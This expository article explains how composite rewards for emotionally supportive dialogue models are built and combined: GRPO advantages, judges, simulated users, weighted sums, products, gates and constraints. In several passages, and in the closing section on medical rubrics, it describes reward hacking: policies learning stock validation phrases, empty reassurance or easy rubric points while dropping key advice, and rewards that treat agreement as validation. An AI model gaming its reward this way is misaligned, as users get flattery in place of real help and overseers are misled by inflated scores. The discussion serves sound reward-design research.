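# Composite reward functions for emotionally supportive dialogue models: how the components are combined, traded off and checked

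## How a dialogue model learns from a reward with several parts

An emotionally supportive dialogue model is a language model adapted to comfort and help people in distress. Many learn partly by imitating transcripts of supportive conversations and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better-rated kind of reply more likely. The scoring procedure can simply check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check a consoling message that way, which is why *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls empathetic dialogue "non-verifiable".

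Developers instead score qualities that they can put into words. They might ask whether a reply is relevant to what the user wrote, whether it offers emotional validation (conveying that the user's feeling is understandable, without necessarily endorsing their beliefs or plans), and whether it is practically helpful. A composite reward combines several of these scores, called components, for the same reply or conversation into the single number that training needs. How developers combine the components matters a lot, because a model's reward can keep rising while its replies become warmer but less useful.

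### Sampling, scoring and updating

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". It writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and sampling from them, so it can answer the same message in many ways. Suppose a user writes that their manager has shut them out again, that they feel worthless, and that they will resign tonight. The policy drafts four replies. Reply A is warm and supports resigning. Reply B acknowledges the hurt and suggests waiting a day. Reply C gives dry practical advice, and reply D offers sympathy that would fit almost any sad message.

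A standard way to learn from such a set is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The policy samples a group of replies to the same conversation, and each reply receives a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward. The result is the reply's advantage, which for reply i in a group of G replies is

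A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_G) / G

When a reply has a positive advantage, the update makes its words more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero calls for no change (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The algorithm limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. The policy then writes new replies and the cycle repeats.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model on exactly this form of the advantage. Each training step took 32 prompts with 16 replies to each, so 512 replies in all, and the run lasted 200 steps. (The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a normalisation that Baldo and colleagues leave out.)

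Because each reply is compared only with the others in its group, the policy learns from the differences between their rewards, and it learns little when those differences are small. Adding 0.2 to the reward of all four replies would change nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that, for models that look up answers, if most replies in a group get the same score, their advantages shrink towards zero, however many of those replies were wrong. Four equally bad replies to the user above would likewise leave the policy unchanged.

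When a reply is scored only at the end, GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every word in it. If reply A scores well because its opening is kind, the sentence encouraging the resignation gets the same advantage as the opening. Training can separate the effects of the two only over many groups, in which kind openings appear both with and without bad advice.

Most setups add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Its usual form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model assign to the text the policy writes. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour wording that the starting model would hardly ever have produced. Training then maximises

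expected reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty (*DeepSeekMath* used 0.04). Lambert describes this as the most popular form of restraint in training on human preferences as of 2026. The worry behind it is that a policy under strong pressure can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, such as repeated phrases or sudden switches of language. Not everyone keeps the penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a variant of GRPO, omits it for simplicity and to save memory. The penalty does not judge the quality of a reply at all, only its distance from old habits, so it holds back good changes along with bad ones.

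### Where the scores come from

A score can come from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences. Each training example is a pair of replies to the same message, with a label for the better one, and the model learns to give that reply the higher score. Baldo and colleagues used a reward model built on clinical psychologists' annotations, so a high score means a psychologist would probably have preferred the reply.

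A judge needs no such training. It is a general language model prompted to score a reply or conversation, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria that may have weights. In Huang and colleagues' system, one model writes a new rubric at every turn of the conversation and another scores the replies against it. All replies in a group share the same rubric, so none can score higher merely because its criteria were easier.

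A third source is a simulated user, a language model that plays the person seeking support. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated user a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. The simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply. The conversation runs for at most ten turns, and the final emotion score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a related design in which a simulated user reacts to several alternative replies, and each reaction counts as +1, 0 or −1. The training signal is a reply's score relative to those of its alternatives.

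Wang and colleagues trained their model on a single emotion score plus a format requirement. The small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of supportive conversations. This may overstate the improvement, because the same kind of simulated user supplied both the training reward and, by default, the test. When Huang and colleagues tested a model trained with this method on the benchmark, with three other language models simulating the user, the gains were smaller but still large. Scores rose from about 9 to 47 with one, 8 to 53 with another and 32 to 65 with the third.

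### One number from several scores

The simplest composite reward is a weighted sum. With three components it reads

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + w3 r3

where each r is a score and each w is the weight the designer gives it. If the weights add up to 1 and the scores run from 0 to 1, so does the reward. This R is what goes into the advantage, and from there on the algorithm works with the total alone. It has no record of whether 0.7 came from three middling scores or from two excellent ones and a poor one. (Designers can also multiply the scores, or turn one of them into a limit that replies must respect.)

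Published rewards vary this pattern. In *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, Keerthana and Gupta (2025) propose a reward that adds weighted scores for user engagement and emotional fit, then subtracts a fixed penalty whenever a reply breaks a safety rule. The paper reports no experiments. Huang and colleagues score what they call cognitive, affective and proactive empathy. These roughly mean understanding the user's situation, validating the user's feelings and strengthening the user's ability to move forward. They average the scores for the criteria within each type of empathy, then take a weighted sum of the three averages.

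*EmoLLM* (2026) adds up several terms for every turn, including a deduction for overthinking, and then adds one emotion reward for the whole conversation. The balance between the turn-level terms and the emotion reward therefore changes with the length of the conversation, even with fixed weights. In a ten-turn conversation, for example, the turn-level terms are counted ten times and the emotion reward once.

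### Why designers split the reward

One reason to split a reward into parts is that an overall score can hide opposite faults. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESCRAG-R1*, worry that warm replies with no clinical grounding give only superficial reassurance, and that accurate but detached replies may alienate a vulnerable person. A judge asked for a single grade could easily give both kinds of reply the same middling mark, and the policy would not learn what either lacked.

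To fix this, they compared pairs of replies from the viewpoints of a client, a counsellor and an outside judge. They kept a pair only if the preferred reply was no worse on any measure and strictly better on at least three, which left 3,667 pairs. They trained a reward model on those pairs to give a single score, and they add a point to that score for correct format. The separate qualities therefore determine which pairs the reward model learns from, but they are not separate terms in the reward.

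Scoring each component separately also shows when training improves one and worsens another. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in general assistants. On one of their datasets, training for helpfulness alone raised the helpfulness score from 2.33 to 9.52 but lowered the harmlessness score from 1.78 to −11.77. Training for harmlessness alone raised harmlessness and lowered helpfulness. Either run would have looked successful to anyone who tracked only the score being trained. Li and colleagues add that a single reward represents an average preference, although people want different things, and that separate rewards can be weighted differently for different people.

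For emotional support, the right weights may even change within one conversation. Huang and colleagues argue that a user may need reassurance first, understanding later, and practical guidance after that. If the reward has separate components, their weights can be adjusted as these needs change. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the emotion reward of Wang and colleagues with their own changing rubric, on the same base model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the score on the supportive-conversation benchmark rose from 46.5 to 91.4. Perhaps more telling is the result on EQBench3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and the analysis of transcripts. The single emotion reward had barely raised that score (from 42.5 to 44.2), and the rubric raised it to 55.9.

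This is decent evidence that the richer reward captured something the emotion score missed. It is weaker evidence that splitting the reward into three parts helped, because the replacement also changed the source of the scores and the criteria, and introduced shifting weights. Any of these four changes could explain much of the result.

Splitting the reward into listed qualities gives a designer control over those qualities, but the list may be incomplete. Baldo and colleagues point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while a reward model trained on people's choices can pick up qualities that are hard to describe. For that reason, they used a single preference score as their counselling reward and added penalties for bad habits as these appeared. Li and colleagues also warn that a weighted sum of conflicting objectives often makes training less stable.

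### The four replies, scored

The scores below for the message about resigning are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Each of the three scores has a weight of one third, so the reward is their mean.

| Reply | Relevance | Validation | Helpfulness | Reward (mean) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warm, in favour of resigning | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 | +0.08 |
| B: acknowledges the hurt, suggests waiting a day | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.73 | +0.15 |
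| C: dry practical advice | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.60 | +0.02 |
| D: stock sympathy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.25 |

Equal weights put B first, which seems right for someone about to make a large decision in a bad hour. But the update also makes A, the reply that favours resigning, more likely, because A scores above the group average of 0.58. A gets a little over half the push that B gets. Whether training encourages a flawed reply depends on the other replies in the group, and A is above average mostly because D scored so low. If the policy had drafted a second reply as good as B instead of D, the average would have been 0.68 and A would have fallen just below it.

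The ranking also depends on the weights. A and B tie on relevance, but A scores 0.3 higher on validation and B scores 0.5 higher on helpfulness. A therefore ranks above B when the weight on validation is more than five thirds of the weight on helpfulness. For example, with weights of 0.2 for relevance, 0.6 for validation and 0.2 for helpfulness, A gets 0.76 and B gets 0.68.

When a model trained on such a reward turns out badly, the right fix depends on the cause. One possible cause is a badly chosen weight, which ranks the wrong reply first even though every score is accurate, as in the case just given. Another is a real trade-off, where improving one quality worsens another, as when added practical advice makes a reply less comforting. Changing the weights then only determines which loss to accept. A third is a hacked score, which rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays the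 same or gets worse. This would happen if the model learned to use stock phrases that score highly for validation but don't comfort anyone.

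## What relevance, emotional validation and helpfulness mean as scores

The scores for replies A to D were invented. To train a real model, a designer has to define each quality and find a way to score replies on it. The score always omits part of the quality, and training doesn't reward the policy for that part.

### Relevance

A reply is relevant if it responds to what the user wrote and fits their situation. Some older dialogue systems measured relevance as similarity. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier reward that calculated how closely a reply resembled the conversation before it. But a reply can score highly on similarity by repeating the user's message almost word for word. Designers can now prompt a judge to rate relevance instead, and a decent judge won't give a high score for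 repetition.

A relevance score may still reward a reply that is on topic but misses the point. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mother at home who writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The base model replied "how wonderful" and asked about her plans. That is relevant to what she wrote, but the scenario described the quiet moment as rare, and the trained model replied that such moments can feel "a little bittersweet". Wang, Zheng and colleagues consider this the better reading. They may be right, but the mother never mentioned being tired, and a reply is also less relevant when it responds to a feeling the user doesn't have.

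### Emotional validation

The standard definition of validation comes from Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for suicidal behaviour and borderline personality disorder. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as communicating to someone that their responses make sense given their life or their present situation.

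Linehan distinguished six levels of validation. A therapist can pay attention, accurately reflect what the person said, put into words what the person left unsaid, explain the person's response by their history or biology, explain it as a normal reaction to present circumstances, or treat the person sincerely as an equal. Bell writes in *Validation* that the most effective level is the one that fits the situation and the goals of the therapy.

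Scoring rubrics tend to treat deeper empathy as always better. For example, Wang and colleagues, who developed RLVER, rated their trained models for empathic depth on a scale of 1 to 5. The top mark goes only to a reply that connects the emotion to the user's underlying values, which someone who has just missed a train may not want.

Validation also works differently for different people and emotions. Kuo and colleagues played two recordings to 126 students and asked them to imagine themselves in each scene. In one, the student's mother rejects them over poor exam marks, and in the other the student makes bad social mistakes in a job interview. After each recording, a computer displayed a message that either 90% of others (validation) or only 10% (invalidation) had reported the emotion the student had rated highest. Students who had more trouble regulating their emotions showed a larger rise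 in positive feeling than other students when the message validated shame or sadness, but a smaller rise when it validated fear. A judge that sees only the text would give the same mark in all these cases.

Kuo and colleagues review earlier experiments suggesting that invalidation makes people feel worse, while validation sometimes calms them and sometimes has no measurable effect. One experiment found no difference between validating and neutral feedback. If this holds for chatbots, much of the benefit comes from avoiding dismissive replies. But a score that rises evenly from 0 to 1 rewards the policy as much for turning adequate validation into lavish validation as for no longer dismissing people.

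Computer scientists often use a scheme whose categories are easier to count. Ashish Sharma and colleagues published it in 2020, and it divides expressed empathy into three mechanisms, each of which can be absent, weak or strong. An emotional reaction expresses the supporter's own warmth or concern ("I'm so sorry, that's upsetting to read"). An interpretation conveys an understanding of what the person feels ("you must feel invisible there"). An exploration asks about something the person hasn't said ("do you feel alone at work in general?").

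Of these, interpretation comes closest to validation, but naming someone's feeling correctly does not necessarily convey that the feeling makes sense.

### Validation, warmth, empathy and agreement

The differences show up best in a hard case. Suppose the user who wants to resign missed a meeting because someone used an old mailing list, but believes that the manager did it to humiliate them. The hurt makes sense, and the belief behind it is false. The policy might reply in any of these ways:

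| Reply | Warm | Shows understanding | Validates the hurt | Agrees with the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Of course it hurts, especially if you think he meant it. Do you know who sent the invitations?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "He's obviously trying to humiliate you." | No | A little | Barely | Yes |
| "Sending you a huge hug! Try not to let it get to you." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Most people feel hurt when a meeting goes ahead without them." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
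| "You're hurt because you judge yourself by your manager's attention." | No | Possibly | No | No |

The remark that most people feel hurt resembles the message in Kuo and colleagues' experiment, which validated a feeling with a percentage and no warmth. The huge hug offers warmth without validation, and the advice that follows it is mildly invalidating. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a study of medical advice from language models, codes supportive statements and emotional validation separately because a reply can contain either one without the other. The remark about the manager's attention may show perceptive empathy, in the sense of understanding what someone feels and why, but it treats the hurt as a fault in the user.

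Therapists don't think validation requires agreement. *SIX LEVELS of VALIDATION*, a public agency's handout on Linehan's scheme, tells readers they can reflect someone's feelings accurately without agreeing or approving. Hadjiosif's *From strategy to process* examines the rationale for validating the "grain of wisdom" in everything a client communicates, including problematic behaviour. In this case, the grain might be that the manager has left the user out before. A reply can acknowledge that this history makes the suspicion understandable and still leave open whether it is right this time. Bell warns that misappraisals are harder to validate and need quite different methods.

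The user also wrote that they feel worthless. Agreeing would mean telling them that they are worthless, which is clearly not validation. Agreement is easy to confuse with validation when the belief flatters the user or blames somebody else, because then agreement is also pleasant to hear.

Anger is harder to validate without also endorsing a judgement, because being angry with the manager partly means believing that he did something wrong. "You have every right to be angry" endorses that belief along with the feeling. "I can see why you'd be angry if he did that on purpose" avoids this but is less warm. Kuo and colleagues expected that validating anger would increase negative emotion, since anger tends to come with certainty and an urge to confront. Their experiment could hardly test this, because anger or disgust was the strongest emotion for only 8 students in the validation condition.

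Designers therefore need to give a validation judge information about what the user believes and, where possible, whether it is true. A judge given only the reply can't reliably tell validation from agreement, and will probably score the reply on its tone instead.

### Helpfulness

A designer needs a narrow definition of helpfulness to keep it separate from validation, such as whether the reply makes the user better able to understand the situation or decide what to do about it. If helpfulness meant anything that leaves the user better off, it would include validation.

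Even in this narrower sense, users differ in how much help they want. Each of the 500 simulated users in RLVER's training set has one of eight hidden intentions. Only 58 want advice on a current difficulty, and another 192 want help analysing or reflecting on their situation. The other half want someone to listen, to empathise, to praise what they did or to agree that they were not at fault. A helpfulness judge that always rewarded advice would train the policy to give at least that half something they don't want.

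The "solution crafting" rubric that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate their trained models comes close to a working definition of helpfulness. A slogan such as "just be happy" gets 1 point, general advice gets 2 and a single concrete step gets 3. A suggestion suited to the user's state and energy gets 4. A reply gets 5 if it also builds the user's confidence, starting from the safest first step.

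No such rubric can measure whether the advice works. Reply B got 0.8 because its suggestion that the user wait a day sounds sensible, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the user is glad of that advice a month later.

### Matching the empathy of a human reply

One way to turn these qualities into rewards is to learn from expert preferences, as Baldo and colleagues did with psychologists' choices. This avoids having to define the qualities. An older approach is EmpRL, which Ma and colleagues built in 2024 around Sharma's three mechanisms.

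They trained three classifiers, one per mechanism, on 3,084 pairs of posts and responses from mental-health forums on Reddit. Each classifier reads a conversation and a reply and estimates how likely it is that the mechanism is absent, weak or strong. During reinforcement learning, the classifiers assess the policy's reply and also a reply that a person wrote to the same conversation. The reward for empathy is

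R = exp(−(L1 + L2 + L3))

where each L is a cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives, for the policy's reply, to the level it found in the human reply. The exponential undoes the logarithms, so the reward is the product of three probabilities. If the classifiers give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the human levels, the reward is 0.36.

EmpRL's reward is highest when the policy matches the person's level of empathy. If the person asked no question, a probing question from the policy lowers the reward. Training therefore doesn't push the policy to become ever more effusive, as it would if more empathy always scored higher.

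The drawback is that every training conversation needs a human reply, and the reward treats this reply as ideal even when it is mediocre. The classifiers also had few training examples of some levels. Only 152 of the 3,084 responses contained a strong emotional reaction, and only 104 contained a weak interpretation.

### A simulated user's emotion

RLVER needs no human reply to copy, because the simulated user reacts to whatever the policy writes. Before training, a language model writes a background story for each user. The story specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower the user's emotion, given the hidden intention. After every reply, the model playing the user then works through five steps:

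1. It analyses what the reply is trying to express.
2. It decides whether the reply fits the purpose of the conversation and the hidden intention.
3. It describes what the character is thinking.
4. It describes how the character feels about the reply.
5. It gives the change in emotion as a number from −10 to +10.

The system adds this number to the running score, so if the user who wants to resign is at 45 and a reply earns +6, the score becomes 51. The new score then sets the mood of the user's next message, which may hint at what the user needs but must not reveal the hidden intention. A user who reaches 100 says thank you and goodbye, while a user whose emotion falls very low leaves. Since a single reply can move the score by at most 10 points, the policy usually has to do well over several turns to earn a high reward.

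Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable", a word that researchers usually apply to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They argue that each change in emotion follows from explicit reasoning about the user's persona, history and goals, so anyone can inspect how the number was produced. This makes the reward easier to audit than an ordinary reward model's output. But the number is still a language model's estimate of how a fictional person would feel, and there is no right answer to check it against.

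*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the simulated user, reports a correlation of 0.82 between that user's emotion scores and ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. The language model DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated user and also filled in the questionnaire, in place of a client, by reading the simulated user's inner thoughts. The high correlation therefore mostly shows that the model was consistent with itself.

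A smaller check with four human annotators is more convincing. They read 100 conversations and judged whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulated user 85% of the time on average, and with one another 79% of the time. So the direction of the change seems about right, at least to people reading the conversations. Nobody has shown that the size of the change is right, and that also affects the reward.

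Scores also depend on which model simulates the user. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o, the average score of the models they tested rose from 46.5 to 64.8, and spot checks found that GPT-4o rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" An equal increase for every reply would cancel out of the advantage, but an extra reward for empty reassurance would not, and the policy would learn to produce it.

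Wang and colleagues reported the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 for their best configuration. It trained the model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that uses a second trained network to estimate advantages, and required the model to write down its thoughts before each reply. Without the written thoughts, PPO reached 61.7. GRPO reached 72.0 with them and 68.3 without. In the best run, the share of conversations that ended with the user at full emotion rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

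The model kept most of its other abilities. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0, and its instruction-following score fell from 70.4 to 68.6.

The emotion score measures how well a reply satisfies the user's hidden intention, which can be a wish for advice or for comfort, so it doesn't correspond to any one of the three qualities. For 66 of the 500 training users, the intention is to hear that they were not at fault. The policy earns reward by agreeing with these users whether or not they were at fault, so the score merges validation with agreement by design.

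### Scores from the supporter's and the seeker's side

PERM, from a different team than RLVER, proposes that a reward should account for both people in the conversation. It draws on Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's 1981 "empathy cycle", in which a supporter understands what the other person feels and expresses that understanding, and the other person receives it.

The policy first writes a private analysis of the user's state and then a reply. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each of the following a mark from 1 to 5, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1:

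- **Resonation** is how accurately the private analysis captures the user's feelings, their causes and the needs behind them.
- **Expression** is how well the reply conveys this understanding, including its warmth and naturalness.
- **Reception** is how supported the user would probably feel on reading the reply.
- **The bystander score** is the quality of the reply as conversation, including whether it is clear, accurate and free of repetition and flattery.

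The first three go into a harmonic mean, a kind of average that a single low score pulls down sharply. The bystander score can only subtract:

R = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception) + 0.5 × (bystander − 1)

A perfect bystander score costs nothing, and the worst costs half a point. (A further penalty discourages very long replies.)

Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on 3,000 short scenarios. This raised its EQ-Bench3 score from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100, while training the same model with a general-purpose reward model raised it to 62.3. They also asked 68 people to compare replies. The abstract reports a 70% preference for PERM, but the results varied a lot between comparisons. People split evenly on the hardest one, which was empathy in everyday scenarios against the model trained with the general-purpose reward. For overall emotional intelligence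 in the more complex EQ-Bench3 scenarios, 72% preferred PERM.

Removing resonation lowered the overall result from 66.6 to 62.3, a larger drop than removing any other single score caused. This is a little surprising, since resonation grades an analysis that the user never reads. It suggests that, at least for a model this small, working out what the person feels contributes more than polishing how the reply sounds.

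The case for scoring both sides is weaker. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a reward based only on the seeker's reaction produces practical but cold replies. But training with RLVER, which uses such a reward, made praise and deep empathy much more common, while specific advice stayed rare. The kind of reply a seeker-based reward favors probably depends on what the simulated seekers want.

### When warmth counts twice

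Expression is the only PERM score that explicitly rewards warmth. Removing it lowered the trained model's warmth on EQ-Bench3 from 12.7 to 12.1 out of 20. Removing reception instead lowered warmth to 11.7, and affected warmth more than it affected any other quality. (The paper's discussion gives 11.7 as the result of removing expression, but its results table gives 12.1.) The gap between 12.1 and 11.7 is small and could be noise, but the reception judge seems to have rewarded warmth too, which would mean that warmth counted at least twice.

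A helpfulness score can also reward comfort. The solution-crafting rubric from RLVER gives its top mark to replies in which the model acts more as a "companion" than an adviser, and returns to "pure companionship" when the user needs no advice. This reasonably describes good support, but combining it with a validation score would reward the policy twice for being comforting.

Suppose the judge scoring the four replies for helpfulness bases 70% of its mark on practical value and 30% on how comforting the reply is, which it rates just as the validation judge does. Reply A's helpfulness then rises from 0.3 to 0.48, because A is so comforting, and reply B's falls from 0.8 to 0.74. With equal weights, A gets a reward of 0.73 and B gets 0.71. The reply that supports resigning tonight now ranks first, although neither the weights nor the validation scores have changed. A overtakes B once comfort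 makes up more than a quarter of the helpfulness mark.

Overlap is not always a mistake, since a designer may believe that comfort is much of what helps people in distress and want it to count for more. But raising the weight on validation is a better way to do this than letting the helpfulness score also reward comfort, because the weight makes the choice visible. To reduce the overlap, the designer could tell the helpfulness judge to ignore tone, or have another model rewrite each reply in emotionally neutral language before the judge sees it.

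### Whether relevance needs its own term

In the worked example, the three best replies, A, B and C, all score 0.8 for relevance, so relevance doesn't separate them and only pushes D down. Without it, the reward is the mean of validation and helpfulness, which is 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.40 for D. The ranking stays the same, but D's advantage rises from −0.25 to −0.15, and C's falls from slightly positive to −0.05. Training would discourage stock sympathy (D) less and would begin to discourage practical advice (C).

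PERM offers some evidence that a separate term is useful. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues removed the bystander score, warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1, but the score for balancing emotional understanding with practical guidance fell from 13.4 to 12.5, and the overall result fell from 66.6 to 64.9. Varying the weight on the bystander score between 0.1 and 1 hardly changed the overall result, so including the term seems to matter more than its exact weight. But the bystander score also covers accuracy, brevity and flattery, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from relevance.

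A stricter validation score might make the relevance term unnecessary. D got 0.7 for validation, though its sympathy would fit almost any sad message. That score is generous by Linehan's definition, because the reply doesn't convey why this person's reaction makes sense. If the validation judge gave D 0.2 instead, D's reward without relevance would be 0.15 and its advantage −0.34, and C's advantage would be slightly positive again. A relevance term is therefore most useful when the validation judge gives high scores to generic sympathy.

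## Adding, multiplying and constraining the scores

A designer who scores replies for relevance, validation and helpfulness needs a rule for combining the scores. The rule determines how much a low score reduces a reply's reward, and whether a high score for another quality can make up for it. Most designers use a weighted sum, but they can also multiply the scores, set minimum scores that a reply must reach, or adjust a weight during training until an average score meets a target.

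This table shows the rewards that the four replies to the user who wants to resign get under three of these rules. Under the gate, a reply that scores below 0.5 on relevance or helpfulness gets a reward of 0, and any other reply gets its validation score.

| Reply | Sum, equal weights | Sum, weights 0.2 (relevance), 0.6 (validation), 0.2 (helpfulness) | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warm, in favour of resigning | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.216 | 0 |
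| B: acknowledges the hurt, suggests waiting a day | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| C: dry practical advice | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.072 | 0.1 |
| D: stock sympathy | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.014 | 0 |

### Weighted sums

In a weighted sum, a gain in one component offsets a loss in another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, an extra 0.1 of validation makes up for a loss of 0.1 in helpfulness. With weights of 0.6 for validation and 0.2 for helpfulness, it makes up for a loss of 0.3.

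The ranking of two replies reverses at a certain ratio of the weights, which can be called their switching ratio. For A and B, this happens when the validation weight is 5/3 of the helpfulness weight. With weights of 0.5 for validation, 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for relevance, both replies score 0.70. Moving even 0.01 between the validation and helpfulness weights then determines which reply training reinforces more.

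A designer can use this to test weights before training, by taking pairs of replies whose proper order is obvious and checking that the weighted scores match it. Useful advice (C) should presumably score higher than stock sympathy (D). D scores higher once the validation weight exceeds the relevance weight plus 4/3 of the helpfulness weight. With a validation weight of 0.6 and the other two at 0.2, that limit is about 0.47, so D scores higher. The update would then discourage practical advice (advantage −0.18) more than stock sympathy (−0.10).

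Such checks cover only the scores as written. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria can still contribute unequally, because a judge may score good and bad replies further apart on one criterion than on another.

### Products and gates

Multiplying the scores increases B's lead. A is still above the group average of 0.17, but its advantage is only about a fifth of B's, compared with more than half under an equally weighted sum.

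When the scores are multiplied, the gain from improving one depends on the others. Raising C's validation from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles its product from 0.072 to 0.144, while raising its helpfulness from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.008. Either change would add 0.033 to the equally weighted sum. A product therefore gives the most reward for improving the weakest score, as does the harmonic mean in PERM.

Designers can still weight a product, but the weights have to be exponents, since multiplying one score by a constant would scale every reply's reward equally. With exponents, A overtakes B when the validation weight is about 2.4 times the helpfulness weight, up from 1.7 times in a sum. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 would thus put A first even in a product. Multiplying the scores makes a low score harder to offset with high ones, but only a score of zero is impossible to offset.

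With a gate, A's validation score of 0.9 doesn't count because its helpfulness is below 0.5, and A's advantage is negative (−0.175) for the first time. C passes the gate but still ends up slightly below average because it barely validates the user's feelings.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to train models that answer questions about images. Yu, Wang and colleagues object that a weighted sum "treats all gains as mutually compensatory". Their rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional. A reply gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. Otherwise, it gets the weighted sum. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, their models scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained only on checkable final answers. The gate was one of several changes, so it may account for only part of the improvement.

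### Constraints

With a constraint, training maximises one score while keeping another above a minimum, or keeping a cost below a maximum. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this approach in Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), an influential early example for language models, to try to make an assistant more helpful without making it more harmful. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings to train a cost model that gives harmful answers a positive score.

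Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Since it is hard to guarantee this for every possible answer, Dai and colleagues put the limit on the average cost. Training then maximises

helpfulness − λ × cost

and alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier λ. The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when the cost is under it, so the designer chooses a limit and training finds the weight. Dai and colleagues argue that a fixed weight risks overemphasising one objective at the expense of the other.

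In the running example, a designer might want as much validation as possible with an average helpfulness of at least 0.6. Leaving relevance aside, each reply's reward is its validation score plus λ times its helpfulness score. With λ at zero, A comes first. But the four replies average only 0.525 for helpfulness, which is 0.075 below the floor. If λ grows by that shortfall after every update and the replies stay the same, λ passes 0.6 at the ninth update and B overtakes A. (This is the switching ratio again, upside down, because λ is the helpfulness weight divided by the validation weight.)

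So at any moment, the policy learns from a weighted sum. Because the floor applies to an average, good replies can still make up for bad ones. With a floor of 0.5, these four replies would already meet the constraint, although A scores 0.3 for helpfulness and D scores 0.1.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee that the trained model is likely to meet the limit. Li and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary training, and say that it often produces harmless but unhelpful answers. Their own results don't fit that last criticism very well. On one of their datasets, Safe RLHF raised helpfulness from 2.33 to 5.02 but harmlessness only from 1.78 to 1.83.

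### Why a sum invites compensation

The most detailed case against weighted sums comes from medical advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge marks each of 20 to 30 criteria as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share that the reply meets. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a sum, meeting a criterion earns the same reward whatever else the reply gets right or wrong.
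2. Some criteria are much easier to meet than others. Deciding correctly how urgently a patient needs care takes clinical reasoning, while a reminder to stay hydrated takes almost none, and the two can earn the same.
3. Training favours whatever raises the expected total, and the easy criteria offer the cheapest gains.
4. The rubric doesn't penalise unrequested material, so adding more of it costs nothing.
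5. The policy can therefore learn to collect easy points while it misses the decision that matters most.

The first premise is simple arithmetic. The second and fourth depend on the rubric, and a careful designer could write one that makes them false. The third is the least certain, because an incentive for a behavior doesn't show that training will produce that behavior. The paper calls this an argument about the objective, not a proof about the training algorithm.

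The incentive can be tested before training, though. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its most important advice and gaining one more medical term.

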